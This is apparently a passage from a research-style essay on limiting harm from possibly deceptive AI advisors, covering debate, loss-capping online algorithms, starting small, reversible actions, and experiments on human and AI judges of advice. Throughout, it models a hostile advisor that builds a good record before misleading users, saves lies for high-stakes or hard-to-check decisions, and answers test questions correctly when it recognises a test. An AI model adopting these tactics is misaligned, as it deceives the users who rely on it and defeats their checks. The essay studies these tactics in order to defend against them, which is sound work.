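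People's own confidence was a useful filter after the debates. In Carro and colleagues' combined results, keeping only answers given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 raised accuracy from 61% to 75%, but discarded almost three quarters of the answers. Taking a vote among several people who had read the debate raised accuracy from 43% to 62.5%. Letting them discuss the debate before voting did not raise it further.

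AI judges gained less consistently. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing. Carro and colleagues also had panels of seven AI judges discuss the debates. When all seven were copies of the same model, judges in the minority were more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one. The reverse was true in panels of different models, which is another reason to prefer judges and advisors that don't share weaknesses.

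A lone advisor that must defend a false answer half the time is a poor model of an ordinary assistant. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested an advisor that chose its own answers to programming and logic problems. A second AI then said whether it agreed, and a weaker AI judged whether the answer was right. Adding this critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five combinations of models and made no clear difference in the other two.

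In the three successful combinations, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected right ones about as often as before. The critic therefore lowered d without lowering h much, which makes filtering more worthwhile. This happened where the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of argument had no measurable effect, so one independent criticism may be enough. These conditions are only a hypothesis, because they are based on five combinations. In addition, none of the critics was trying to deceive the judge.

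The user's own answer can also be one of those compared. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared letting a person accept or reject an AI's advice with a procedure in which the person and the AI answer separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. This procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, which included medical diagnosis and spotting misinformation. Berger and colleagues attribute the difference to people's limited ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice.

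The procedure also limits what a hostile AI can do. Suppose people answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. An AI that is always right would raise accuracy to 96%, and one that is always wrong would lower it to 64%. Although the AI can't persuade anyone to make a mistake, it can confirm one the first person has already made.

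## Using advice while capping the loss

Letting an AI supply only one of several answers limits the harm it can do, even if it is always wrong. A user with a single advisor can set a similar limit by letting a suggestion change the decision only as much as a fixed cap on the loss allows, rather than accepting or rejecting the suggestion outright. The cap holds even if the advice is hostile, so the user doesn't have to detect deception.

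Computer scientists study such caps in online algorithms, which are methods for making decisions one after another without knowing what comes next. Angelopoulos, Dürr and colleagues (2019), in *Online Computation with Untrusted Advice*, let a malicious source choose the advice and rate each method by two numbers. Both compare the user's cost with the lowest cost possible for someone who knew the future:

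- **Consistency** is the highest this ratio can be when the advice is right.
- **Robustness** is the highest it can be whatever the advice.

Lower is better for both, and 1 is perfect.

### Renting or buying skis

In the standard example, a skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 10, without knowing how long the season will last. With hindsight, the skier would rent for a season shorter than ten days and otherwise buy on the first day, so the lowest possible cost is never more than 10. Without a forecast, the best fixed plan is to rent for nine days and buy on the tenth. This plan costs at most 19 when 10 would have been enough, a ratio of 1.9.

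Suppose an advisor forecasts whether the season will last at least ten days. Under blanket trust, the skier buys at once if the advisor predicts a long season and rents every day if the advisor predicts a short one. This costs as little as possible when the forecast is right. But if the advisor predicts a short season and it lasts 1,000 days, the skier pays 1,000 instead of 10, and a longer season would make the ratio worse.

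*Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024) gives a rule, first published in 2018, that limits this loss. The skier chooses a number λ between 0 and 1, where a smaller λ means more trust in the forecast. The skier buys on day 10λ if the forecast is long and on day 10/λ if it is short. Consistency is at most 1 + λ, and robustness is at most 1 + 1/λ.

| Policy | Buy if forecast is long | Buy if forecast is short | Consistency | Robustness |
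|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket trust | day 1 | never | 1 | no limit |
| λ = 0.1 | day 1 | day 100 | 1.1 | 11 |
| λ = 0.5 | day 5 | day 20 | 1.5 | 3 |
| λ = 1 (ignore the forecast) | day 10 | day 10 | 2 | 2 |

The formulas slightly overstate the ratios when skis cost only 10. With λ at 0.5, the exact ratios are 1.4 and 2.9. A skier who follows a correct long forecast pays 14, while one who ignores it pays 19. If the forecast is long but the season ends on day 5, the skier pays 14 instead of 5. If the forecast is short but the season lasts at least 20 days, the skier pays 29 instead of 10.

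With λ at 0.1, the skier behaves like one who trusts the forecast blindly, except that the skier gives up on a short forecast after 99 days of renting. This caps the ratio at about 11, when it would otherwise be unlimited.

Angelopoulos and colleagues use a variant in which the skier buys on day 10 whenever the forecast is short. If the forecast is right, the season ends before day 10, so the precaution costs nothing. If it is wrong, the skier pays at most 19 instead of 29. However, small errors cost more. If the forecast is nine days and the season lasts eleven, buying on day 10 costs 19, while waiting until day 20 would have cost 11.

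A rule can also depend on the exact number of days in the forecast. *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Li, Christianson and Li, 2025) looks for the best trade-off for each forecast. If the forecast is 11 days, the skier can rent for 11 days and buy on the twelfth if the season continues. That costs 1.1 times the optimum if the forecast is right and at most 2.1 times if it is wrong. Both ratios are lower than those of the λ = 0.5 rule.

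### How much trust to allow

*Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that the user has to choose λ before learning whether the advice was right. One way is to minimise the average of the two ratios in the table, weighted by the chance p that the advisor is honest. The best λ is then the square root of (1 − p)/p, which is 0.5 when p is 80% and about 0.1 when p is 99%. If p is 50% or less, the user should ignore the forecast. The earlier expected-value thresholds also depended on p, but here the loss stays capped even if the estimate of p is bad.

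Ratios can mislead a user who cares about money. If the skier trusts a forecast of a long season and it turns out false, she pays at most 9 more than if she had ignored it, whether she buys on day 1 or day 5. If the forecast is true, she saves 9 by buying on day 1 but only 5 by buying on day 5. Waiting until day 5 therefore reduces the gain but not the worst loss. It does make a loss less likely, because a false forecast does no harm if the season ends before day 5.

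The cap is also measured against the best decision in hindsight, not against what the user would have done alone, so a user who insists on never doing worse than the default action can't use these rules.

### Why protection costs something

No cleverer rule can avoid the trade-off. Suppose the skier wants to pay at most 1.4 times the optimum when the advice is right, and the advisor correctly forecasts 15 days. The optimum is 10, so the skier can spend at most 14. Renting throughout would cost 15, so the skier has to buy by day 5. But a deceptive advisor can give the same forecast when the season will end on the day the skier buys. If that is day 5, the skier pays 14 instead of 5, a ratio of 2.8. Buying earlier makes the ratio worse.

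Angelopoulos and colleagues prove in this way that no fixed rule can beat their variant, however detailed the advice is. More detail doesn't help because a deceptive advisor can copy it. Wei and Zhang (2020) state in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* that, when skis are expensive, a fixed rule with a consistency of 1 + λ has a robustness of at least 1 + 1/λ.

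A skier who picks the buying day at random can do better on average. Wei and Zhang's formula for random rules gives a consistency of about 1.22 with a robustness of 3, compared with 1.5 for the best fixed rule. This assumes that the season's length doesn't depend on the random choice and that the skier draws the day from a limited range. Tossing a coin to decide whether to trust the forecast completely or ignore it doesn't cap the loss, as Zhao and colleagues point out. If the forecast predicts a short season and the season lasts 1,000 days, that skier pays about 510 on average instead of 10.

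In other problems, accepting slightly worse results with good advice can greatly reduce the loss from bad advice. For packing items into as few bins as possible, Angelopoulos and colleagues give a method that uses at most about 1.5 times the optimal number of bins with good advice and 6 times with hostile advice. Allowing 1.55 times the optimal number with good advice lowers the limit for hostile advice to 5.1 times.

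### Results from 2025 and 2026

The largest recent improvement is in scheduling. A computer must run several jobs of unknown length and keep the total waiting time low by finishing short jobs first. An advisor predicts which jobs are shortest. If the computer ignores the prediction and divides its time equally among all unfinished jobs, the total waiting time is at most twice the minimum possible.

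Benomar and Perchet (2026), in *Pareto-optimal Non-Clairvoyant Scheduling with Predictions*, found the exact trade-off for fixed rules, which had been an open question since the first papers on the subject. Earlier methods that came within 1% of the optimum with a correct prediction could reach about 100 times the optimum with a bad one. The new method reduces this to about 10 times. If a user accepts a worst case of three times the optimum, the result is at most 16% above the optimum when the prediction is correct.

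At every moment, the user checks how the total waiting time would compare with the best possible total if every unfinished job ended immediately. Suppose there are ten jobs and the user runs the supposedly shortest one alone for an hour. All ten have then waited an hour, for a total of ten hours. If the other nine turn out to need only a second each, the user could have finished them first and kept the total to about one hour. The ratio is already 10, so a user with a cap of 3 would have had to give the other jobs some time earlier. The user follows the prediction as fast as this check allows. Benomar and Perchet prove that every fixed rule with the same cap has to pass the check at every moment, because a hostile source could make the worst case happen at any point.

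Kim and Fan (2026), in *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice*, study forecasts that give probabilities. The skier works out the best buying day from the forecast, then moves it if necessary into a safe range that caps the loss even if the source is deliberately misleading. If skis cost 30 and λ is one third, the range runs from day 10 to day 90. If the forecast gives equal odds to a season of 20 days and one of 60, buying after 20 days costs 35 on average, compared with 39 for buying on day 10 and 40 for waiting until day 90.

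*Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality* (2026) measures the extra cost in money instead of as a ratio and still finds a trade-off. If skis cost b, an algorithm whose extra cost is at most about √b when the predicted probabilities are right can have an extra cost of about b log b when they are wrong.

Calibration can improve the average case. According to *Algorithms with Calibrated Machine Learning Predictions* (2025), a skier with calibrated forecasts can keep the expected ratio to 1.8 or less and still achieve the optimum when the forecasts are perfect. This protection, like any that relies on a record of calibration, ends when the advisor starts to lie.

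Exact trade-offs for random rules are still known for only a few problems, including ski rental and a game of guessing a hidden number with rising bids, according to *The Pareto Frontier of Randomized Learning-Augmented Online Bidding* (2026). None of these guarantees carries over automatically to advice from a language model. Zhao and colleagues note that free text needs a precise meaning and a measure of error before any such theorem can apply, and even then someone has to prove the new case.

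### Starting with small stakes

Outside these well-defined problems, a user can limit the loss by first asking for advice on decisions that matter little. Rauch and Watson (1999), in *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment*, study firms that do this with unfamiliar suppliers by placing a trial order or running a pilot project before a large contract. The trial shows whether the supplier can do the work, but a hostile supplier could do the trial well to win the contract.

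A deceptive advisor has reason to wait before giving bad advice only if the stakes rise fast enough. In the two-round reputation example, waiting benefited the advisor only if the second stake was more than twice the first. The same limit applies at every step of a longer series if the advisor again gains whatever the user loses and the user stops listening after one bad suggestion.

A user who raises the stakes by 90% each time gives this advisor a reason to lie at once, when the user has only 1 to lose. An advisor that passes can advise on a decision worth 100 after eight good suggestions, whereas it would need about a hundred if every suggestion were worth 1. Even a very suspicious user benefits. If the advisor has only a 1% chance of being honest, the user still gains about 1.9 on average over the nine decisions, because the user gains far more from an honest advisor than the 1 they lose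 to a deceptive one.

The economist Joel Watson reaches a similar conclusion in *Starting Small and Commitment*, which models two partners who are unsure of each other. In the best arrangements, the stakes generally start small and grow, bad partners soon reveal themselves, and good partners can cooperate however pessimistic they were at first. An online experiment in *Gradualism in a principal agent interaction* offers some support. People who depended on a partner earned more when the stakes started small than when they were equal throughout.

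The user has to keep to the schedule. After the first good suggestion, the user may want to go straight to the decision worth 100, reasoning that a deceptive advisor would already have lied. But a deceptive advisor that expects this will give one good suggestion and wait to lie until that decision. Watson likewise contrasts the quick separation in his model with what happens when the partners can renegotiate.

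The schedule also depends on what the advisor wants. If it values harming the user ten times as much as it minds helping, the stakes can rise by only about 10% at a time, and the user needs roughly fifty good suggestions to reach a decision worth 100. If it doesn't mind helping at all, it will wait to do harm however slowly the stakes rise. The user could make waiting risky by giving the advisor a 10% chance of being replaced after each suggestion. The stakes could then rise by about 11% at a time, but only about 1% of honest advisors would last long enough to advise on the decision worth 100.

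A random test avoids this problem if the advisor must give all its advice in advance. *Learning-Augmented Online Bipartite Matching in the Random Arrival Order Model* (2025) describes a method for pairing arriving requests with a fixed set of resources, using predictions of what each request will need. The user checks the predictions against the first arrivals, then either follows them or switches to a method that ignores them. The result is nearly perfect when the predictions are right and nearly as good as the fallback method when they are wrong. The check works because the requests arrive in random order, so the early ones are typical of the rest. An advisor that can wait to see which decisions are important could make its early advice much better than its later advice.

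Users often can't control the stakes. A company may consult an AI on small purchases for months and then face a crisis that threatens its survival. The company can take the default action on any decision much larger than those the advisor has handled, but then it has no help when help matters most. The stakes also add up across users. If 10,000 people each risk a small amount on the same advisor, the advisor can wait until all of them depend on it and then mislead them on the same day.

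### Preferring actions that can be undone

Reversible actions cap the loss even when the stakes are large. Suppose the ski shop will take the skis back after one day and refund 8 of the 10 the skier paid. A skier who buys at once on a false long forecast then loses only 2 if the season lasts a day. The worst ratio falls from 10 to 5, which occurs when the season lasts two days. In scheduling, Wei and Zhang note that no method can offer a useful guarantee if the user can't interrupt a job after starting it.

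The cap is whatever it takes to undo the action plus the harm done before then. If a company can restore its old software in an hour but takes three months to notice sabotage, it suffers three months of damage and needs an hour for the repair. Some of the damage may be permanent, since restoring the software won't recover stolen customer records. Reversibility therefore protects best against harm the user notices quickly, so a deceptive advisor has reason to choose harm that takes longer to notice.

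The ability to go back can also disappear gradually. A hospital might let an AI schedule its operations, expecting that staff can take over again at any time. After five years, the staff who knew how to schedule operations may have left. The hospital would then have lost the default action it was relying on, even though each day's schedule was easy to change. Having staff regularly do the scheduling without the AI would preserve that option, but would be somewhat less efficient.

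Some decisions can't be made small or reversible. If an AI proposes releasing an engineered organism that will spread by itself, the user can only release it or not. Releasing it with a probability of one in ten would cut the expected loss by 90%, but would not limit the harm if it were released. The user can cap that harm only by rejecting the proposal, even though it may be excellent. The user can still ask for a version that allows a smaller first step, such as an organism that can't reproduce. But a successful trial would not show that the self-spreading version was safe, and a patient deceptive advisor would willingly make the trial succeed.

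## How well people and AI systems tell good advice from bad

If a user can't limit the loss from bad advice, the check has to reject that advice. The earlier calculations assumed how often the check passes honest and deceptive suggestions. Researchers have measured something close to those rates in people and AI systems, and the rate for deceptive suggestions is often worryingly similar to the rate for honest ones.

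The most informative experiments record the user's answer both before and after the advice. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures in 2023 that use only the cases where the advice could correct or mislead the user:

- **Relative AI reliance:** of the questions that the user first got wrong and the AI got right, the share on which the user switched to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance:** of the questions that the user first got right and the AI got wrong, the share on which the user kept the right answer.

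For advice that contradicts the user, relative AI reliance corresponds to h, and one minus relative self-reliance corresponds to d. A compliant user who accepts 80% of all contrary advice, good or bad, scores 80% on relative AI reliance and 20% on relative self-reliance, while a stubborn user who accepts 20% of it gets the reverse. Neither can tell good advice from bad, but a user who scores 80% on both measures can. If the AI is right nine times in ten, the compliant user will still get more answers right than the stubborn one, so a rise in accuracy doesn't show that users have become better at judging advice.

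*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed five public datasets covering 1,074 people. In one of them, 244 people each made 24 judgements about art with help from an AI that was wrong on five. On those five, their accuracy fell from 51% before the advice to 34% after it. In a similar task, accuracy fell from 51% to 44% among 223 people with an average of about 15 years' experience in dermatology.

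The dermatologists lost less, but apparently not because they were better at spotting bad advice:

| Task | Switched to the right answer after good advice | Gave up the right answer after bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Art | 31% | 33% |
| Dermatology | 10% | 15% |

They changed their minds less often whatever the advice was. On these averages, neither group distinguished good advice from bad, although people may also have been less sure of their correct answers in the cases the AI got wrong. In the art task, people who were more accurate when the AI was wrong tended to be less accurate when it was right (a correlation of −0.42). This would be expected if people differed mainly in how readily they deferred to the AI. The pattern was weaker in dermatology.

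Another dataset, from a trip-planning task, shows why it matters to record people's answers before they see the advice. Across six versions of the task, people's final accuracy on questions where the AI was wrong ranged from 21% to 72%. Most of that range came from how hard the versions were rather than how much damage the bad advice did, since average accuracy on those questions was 47% before the advice and 46% after it.

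### What people learn from an advisor's record

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how an advisor's record changes people's response to its next suggestion. People first answered 30 two-choice questions, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be at the same size. The questions were tricky enough that students got about half right, no better than guessing.

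Each person then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The advisor argued for the answer the researchers had assigned it. It was right on all, half or none of the first four questions, which gave it a track record. On the fifth question it always disagreed with the person's first answer. Some people learned the correct answer after every conversation, and others never did.

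The table gives the share of people who adopted the advisor's answer to the fifth question:

| Experiment and fifth question | Outcome feedback | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the person was unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: the person was unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: the person was sure and right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: the person was sure and right | No | 38% | – | 48% |
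| 4: the person was sure, AI advisor | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: the person was sure, human advisor | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

Without outcome feedback, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times. The gap between 48% and 38% in the third experiment could be due to chance. With feedback, people followed the AI with the good record much more often.

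That was partly sensible learning, but in the third experiment the advisor always argued for a false answer to the fifth question, so everyone who followed it made a mistake. Two thirds of the people who had seen a perfect record gave up a correct answer that they had typically been about 95% sure of, compared with 38% of those who had an equally good advisor but received no feedback. Feedback protected people from an advisor that had been bad all along, but left them more exposed to one that had been good and then turned bad. A deceptive advisor that gave good advice to gain trust before exploiting it would produce this sequence.

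Trust in advisors started high, although Jones and colleagues had expected it to grow as an advisor proved itself. In the fourth experiment, the AI persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it in their first conversation, when it had no track record. Feedback mostly lowered trust in advisors that failed.

People did not always act on their doubts about an advisor. In the first experiment, 61% of those who met the always-wrong advisor adopted its answer, yet the group then rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7. In the second, people without feedback resisted false answers fairly often in the first four conversations, but this did not make them warier in the fifth. Jones and colleagues suggest that these people were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

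People also could not tell a mistaken advisor from a hostile one. When asked to explain the always-wrong advisor's errors, they rated "it made mistakes" 5.7 out of 7 and "it had instructions to mislead" 5.9. The distinction matters because only a hostile advisor can save its errors for the most important decisions.

Human advisors gained almost nothing from a good track record, perhaps because their arguments undermined it. Even when defending a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations (one claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall), compared with 5% for the AI.

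These rates of persuasion are far higher than in most similar studies. Participants earned nothing for right answers, most were students, and the questions were puzzles that few people care about. People may well be harder to persuade on decisions that affect them. Both AI advisors, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, are also old models now.

The chess dataset that Liu reanalysed shows a similar weakness over a longer run of decisions. Players chose 30 moves with advice from an AI. For one group, 80% of the advice was good for the first 20 moves and only 20% after that. These players chose a good move 70% of the time just before the change, 21% over the next five moves and 33% over the last five. The 21% is almost exactly the score they would have got by following every suggestion. Their own first choices had not become worse, so the advice caused the drop.

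The players adapted slowly. By the end, only four of the 48 whose earlier results were good enough to compare had returned to 90% of their former level. If an advisor had turned hostile after 20 moves, the players would hardly have resisted it for several moves.

### Why the truth had so little advantage

In experiments by Jones and colleagues, an AI advisor usually convinced people even when it argued for a false answer. In the first experiment, it convinced 82% of people when it argued for a false answer to the fifth question and 76% when it argued for a true one, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all four experiments, counting only the conversations in which the truth of the claim did not depend on the advisor's record, the AI succeeded somewhat more often with true answers (81%) than with false ones (71%).

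The AI persuaded people who were wrong more often than people who were right, but almost all of that difference came from people who were already confident. Jones and colleagues estimate that at 50% confidence, the AI would persuade 83% of people who were wrong and 82% of those who were right, compared with 77% and 60% at 90% confidence. People who are unsure are the most likely to ask for advice, and they usually lack the knowledge to spot a bad argument.

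We can put these estimates into the earlier formulas, again supposing that good advice gains 10 and bad advice loses 20. If the user's check passes 83% of good suggestions and 82% of bad ones, filtering is the best policy only when the chance that the advisor is honest is between about 0.66 and 0.68. With 77% and 60%, the range widens to between 0.61 and 0.78, so a confident user's judgement is useful but still a weak check.

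Confidence was also a poor guide to being right. Of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence, 45% were wrong. The researchers had picked questions that mislead people, so the figure would be lower for ordinary questions. Still, people who resisted advice whenever they felt sure would have kept many wrong answers.

Some false answers were hard to defend. One question was when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day had been half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9, and when GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5, it gave up its position in 54% of conversations. Across all the questions, the models gave up in 8% of the conversations where they were defending a falsehood, and in only one of 1,467 where they were defending the truth. If Jones and colleagues leave out the conversations where the model gave up, the overall advantage of true answers falls just short of statistical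 significance.

The sourdough puzzle is easy to check in one step, which is probably why the false answer failed. The advisors in this experiment had to lie wherever the researchers told them to. A deceptive advisor that could choose where to lie would avoid lying about puzzles like this, so it might be even more convincing.

People who claimed expertise in physics, logic or probability were no harder to mislead than others. People who said they enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade. The AI was also more persuasive when its first message flattered the person, but the flattery was not randomly assigned, so it may not have caused the difference.

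### Showing more of the advisor's reasoning

People who can't judge a bare conclusion might be able to judge the steps behind it. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* by asking 240 people whether the asking price of each of 16 used cars was reasonable or too high. An AI gave a verdict on each car and was right for 75% of them. Some people saw only the verdict. Others also saw written explanations, the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs alone and from the technical specifications alone, or both.

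People went against the AI in 30.5% of decisions. They overrode right advice in 20.8% of all decisions and wrong advice in 9.7%, so an override was about twice as likely to create an error as to fix one. But the AI was right 75% of the time, so people had three times as much right advice to override as wrong advice. They overrode 28% of the right advice and 39% of the wrong advice, so they could tell the two apart, but not well enough to improve on the AI's accuracy. Their own accuracy ranged from 62% with the simplest display to 67% with the fullest, below the 75% they would have reached by following all of the AI's advice.

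The fullest display made people more accurate because it made them more likely to follow the AI's advice, whether right or wrong. People who saw everything accepted 77% of the right advice and 65% of the wrong advice, compared with 68% and 56% for people who saw only the verdict. If those rates stayed the same for a worse AI, the fullest display would help only if the AI was right more than about 47% of the time. With an AI that was right a quarter of the time, it would lower people's accuracy from about 50% to 46%, a harm that a company would miss if it tested the display only with a reliable AI.

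People deferred to the AI more when they saw that its separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications agreed. Showing this agreement reduced the share of errors that people caught from 37.5% to 25%, while showing a conflict had no effect. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate in both situations, so agreement was no evidence that it was right. Both assessments also came from the same model, so neither independently confirmed the other.

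Written explanations had a similar effect. They raised acceptance of correct advice from 70% to 75%, while the share of errors that people caught went from 40% to 38%, a drop that could be due to chance. People received no feedback in this experiment, so they could not have learned how reliably agreement or conflict between the assessments indicated whether the advice was correct.

How much people like an advisor's reasons may also have little to do with whether the advice is sound. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 2026) used a questionnaire to measure 121 people's values, then showed them everyday dilemmas, such as whether to accept a promotion or keep more time for one's children. Three AI advisors responded to each dilemma. The first recommended the option that the person's values favoured and argued from those values. The second recommended the same option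 but gave reasons the person cared less about. The third argued from the person's values for the opposite option.

When people picked an advisor to consult, they chose the last one 40% of the time, the first 31% and the second 29%. Moral dilemmas have no agreed correct answers, so the experiment doesn't directly measure how well people tell good advice from bad. People may have wanted to hear the other side from someone who shared their concerns. That is a healthy wish, but a deceptive advisor could exploit it by arguing for what it wants in terms of what the user cares about.

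The preference disappeared when Park and colleagues asked which advisor people would use for new tasks. The share who refused all three rose from 12% for consulting an advisor to 27% for letting it draft a message and 38% for letting it act on their behalf. People seem to trust advisors less when they would have to give up more control. This caution is crude protection, but it doesn't require them to spot a bad suggestion.

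### People who ignore good advice

People can also follow advice too little, as *Decreasing Differences in Expert Advice* (Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul, 2024) found among 102 players at chess tournaments in Lebanon. Each player judged 20 positions by choosing one of four evaluations, saw an adviser's answers and could then revise. One adviser was an International Master, stronger than everyone in the sample, and was right 75% of the time. The other played for fun and was right 15% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Players could win $10 if an answer drawn at random was correct.

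Among players who knew their adviser was the master, the weaker half kept their own answer 47% of the time when the master disagreed with them, and the stronger half did so 53% of the time. Copying the master would have made anyone right 75% of the time. Across all players, whether or not they knew who was advising them, the master's advice raised accuracy only from 31% to 43% in the weaker half and from 42% to 51% in the stronger half.

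Bouacida and colleagues compared this with the simple rule of following an adviser who is right more often than you are. After getting the master's advice, the weaker players were 30 percentage points less accurate than if they had followed the rule, and the stronger players were 22 points less accurate. Players who said they liked to be in control were somewhat more likely to keep their own answers, though the evidence for this is weak.

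Players who didn't know which adviser they had showed no sign of telling its good answers from its bad ones, and they rejected most of them. The weaker half of the players kept 64% of their own answers when the adviser contradicted them, and the stronger half kept 80%.

This stubbornness also protected them from bad advice. The bad adviser lowered the weaker players' accuracy by only 5 points and the stronger players' by 3, while obeying him would have cut both groups to 15%. If the two advisers were equally likely, obeying every answer would gain the weaker players about 14 points on average, compared with the 3 they actually gained. The stronger players would gain 3.2 points by obeying, compared with the 2.8 they actually gained. So when the stronger players couldn't tell who was advising them, their reluctance to listen lost them only 0.4 points on average. They lost much more only when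 they knew that the advice came from the master.

These players rejected far more advice than the students did, probably in part because they were good at the task and so more attached to their own answers. They also received answers with no supporting argument. In their third experiment, Jones and colleagues replaced the conversation with a one-line hint for half of the people, and the share who adopted the AI's false answer to the fifth question fell from 42% to 17%. The *Deception Chess* players, who could talk with their advisors, were also much more willing to follow them. How advice is delivered may matter as much as its quality in determining how much of it people accept.

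### AI agents under repeated pressure

AI systems now take advice from other AI systems, and researchers can test them over many more encounters than a person would sit through. In *CONSCIENTIA*, Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026) built a simplified map of New York on which 150 travelling agents tried to reach their destinations without passing certain billboards, while another 100 agents tried to talk them into passing those billboards. No agent knew which side another was on. All of them ran on Qwen3-4B, a small language model, and the researchers retrained them ten times on the results of earlier rounds.

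The design scores the two kinds of error separately, measuring how often a traveller refuses a hostile agent's suggestion to go to a billboard and how often it refuses a harmless suggestion from a fellow traveller. This is useful because an agent that refused everything would do perfectly on the first measure and terribly on the second.

Judged by individual suggestions, training made the travellers better at telling hostile advice from harmless advice, not just more or less trusting. They refused more than 90% of hostile suggestions throughout, and in later rounds they refused fewer harmless ones.

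Even in the best round, 70.7% of the travellers ended up at a billboard. Refusing 90% of hostile suggestions gives little protection against an adversary that keeps making them. In Sinha and colleagues' data, 57% of travellers that met one hostile agent reached a billboard, compared with 95% of those that met several. Of the travellers that refused their first hostile suggestion, 85% eventually reached a billboard.

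The count includes travellers that wandered past a billboard on their own, so it overstates how many were persuaded. Travellers that were lost for longer would also have met more hostile agents, so the comparison between one meeting and several is hard to interpret. Even so, many of the failures looked like confusion. A traveller would reject a bad suggestion, hear more conflicting advice, lose track of its own plan and drift towards a billboard anyway.

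The travellers were safest after the eighth round of training, when the fewest reached a billboard, but most successful after the tenth, when 57% reached their destinations, up from 46% before training. A larger model might keep to its plan much better, but anyone who tests it on one hostile suggestion at a time and is satisfied with a score above 90% could still make the same mistake.

### What makes people better judges

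Several of the measures that seem most natural change only how much people trust the advice overall, as more detailed displays did in the used-car experiment. In another dataset that Liu reanalysed, in which 249 people worked on logic problems, a tutorial did not change even that. It made people who had misjudged their own performance about a third more accurate about it, but their results when the AI was wrong did not improve.

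Telling people who the advisor was helped them. The chess players followed about 40% of the master's contrary answers and only 10–14% of the casual player's. Knowing an advisor's skill helps when the danger is incompetence, but a hostile advisor may also have an excellent rating, and in chess it would need that skill to mislead players.

Being able to argue with the advisor also seems to help people tell good advice from bad, though it leads them to accept more of both. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, people without feedback who talked with the AI during the first four questions adopted 81% of its true answers and 48% of its false ones when they had first disagreed. Those given one-line hints adopted 25% of the true answers and 32% of the false ones. Because conversation increased the adoption of false answers, a user who was nearly certain that the advisor was hostile would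 be better off with hints. The evidence for conversation is tentative because each advisor was either always right or always wrong over those four questions, and the benefit did not appear on the first question alone.

Mishra and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people became better at telling right advice from wrong when displays estimated how likely a particular answer was to be correct, described where the AI tends to go wrong, or reported how uncertain it was. Such information is relevant to the particular case, unlike a longer account of how the AI reached its view. But a deceptive advisor that supplies its own estimate can report high confidence in its worst suggestions, so the estimate has to come from a source the advisor doesn't control, such as the second AI that Elasky and colleagues used as a critic.

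Liu also mentions an experiment by Nair and colleagues (2025) in which wrong advice misled people less often when they had asked for help than when it came unasked. Giving advice only on request is easy to arrange, but being misled less often counts as better judgement only if people who ask still make full use of the right advice.

Outcome feedback had the largest effect in these experiments, but it is often missing in practice. People mostly ask about things they don't know, and the results of financial or medical advice may take years to appear. A user could get some feedback by mixing in questions whose answers they already have. These would soon expose a bad advisor, but a deceptive one would answer them correctly if it recognised the test or was waiting to mislead the user later. The user would then be in the same position as the students who saw four right answers in a row and gave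 up a correct answer on the fifth question.
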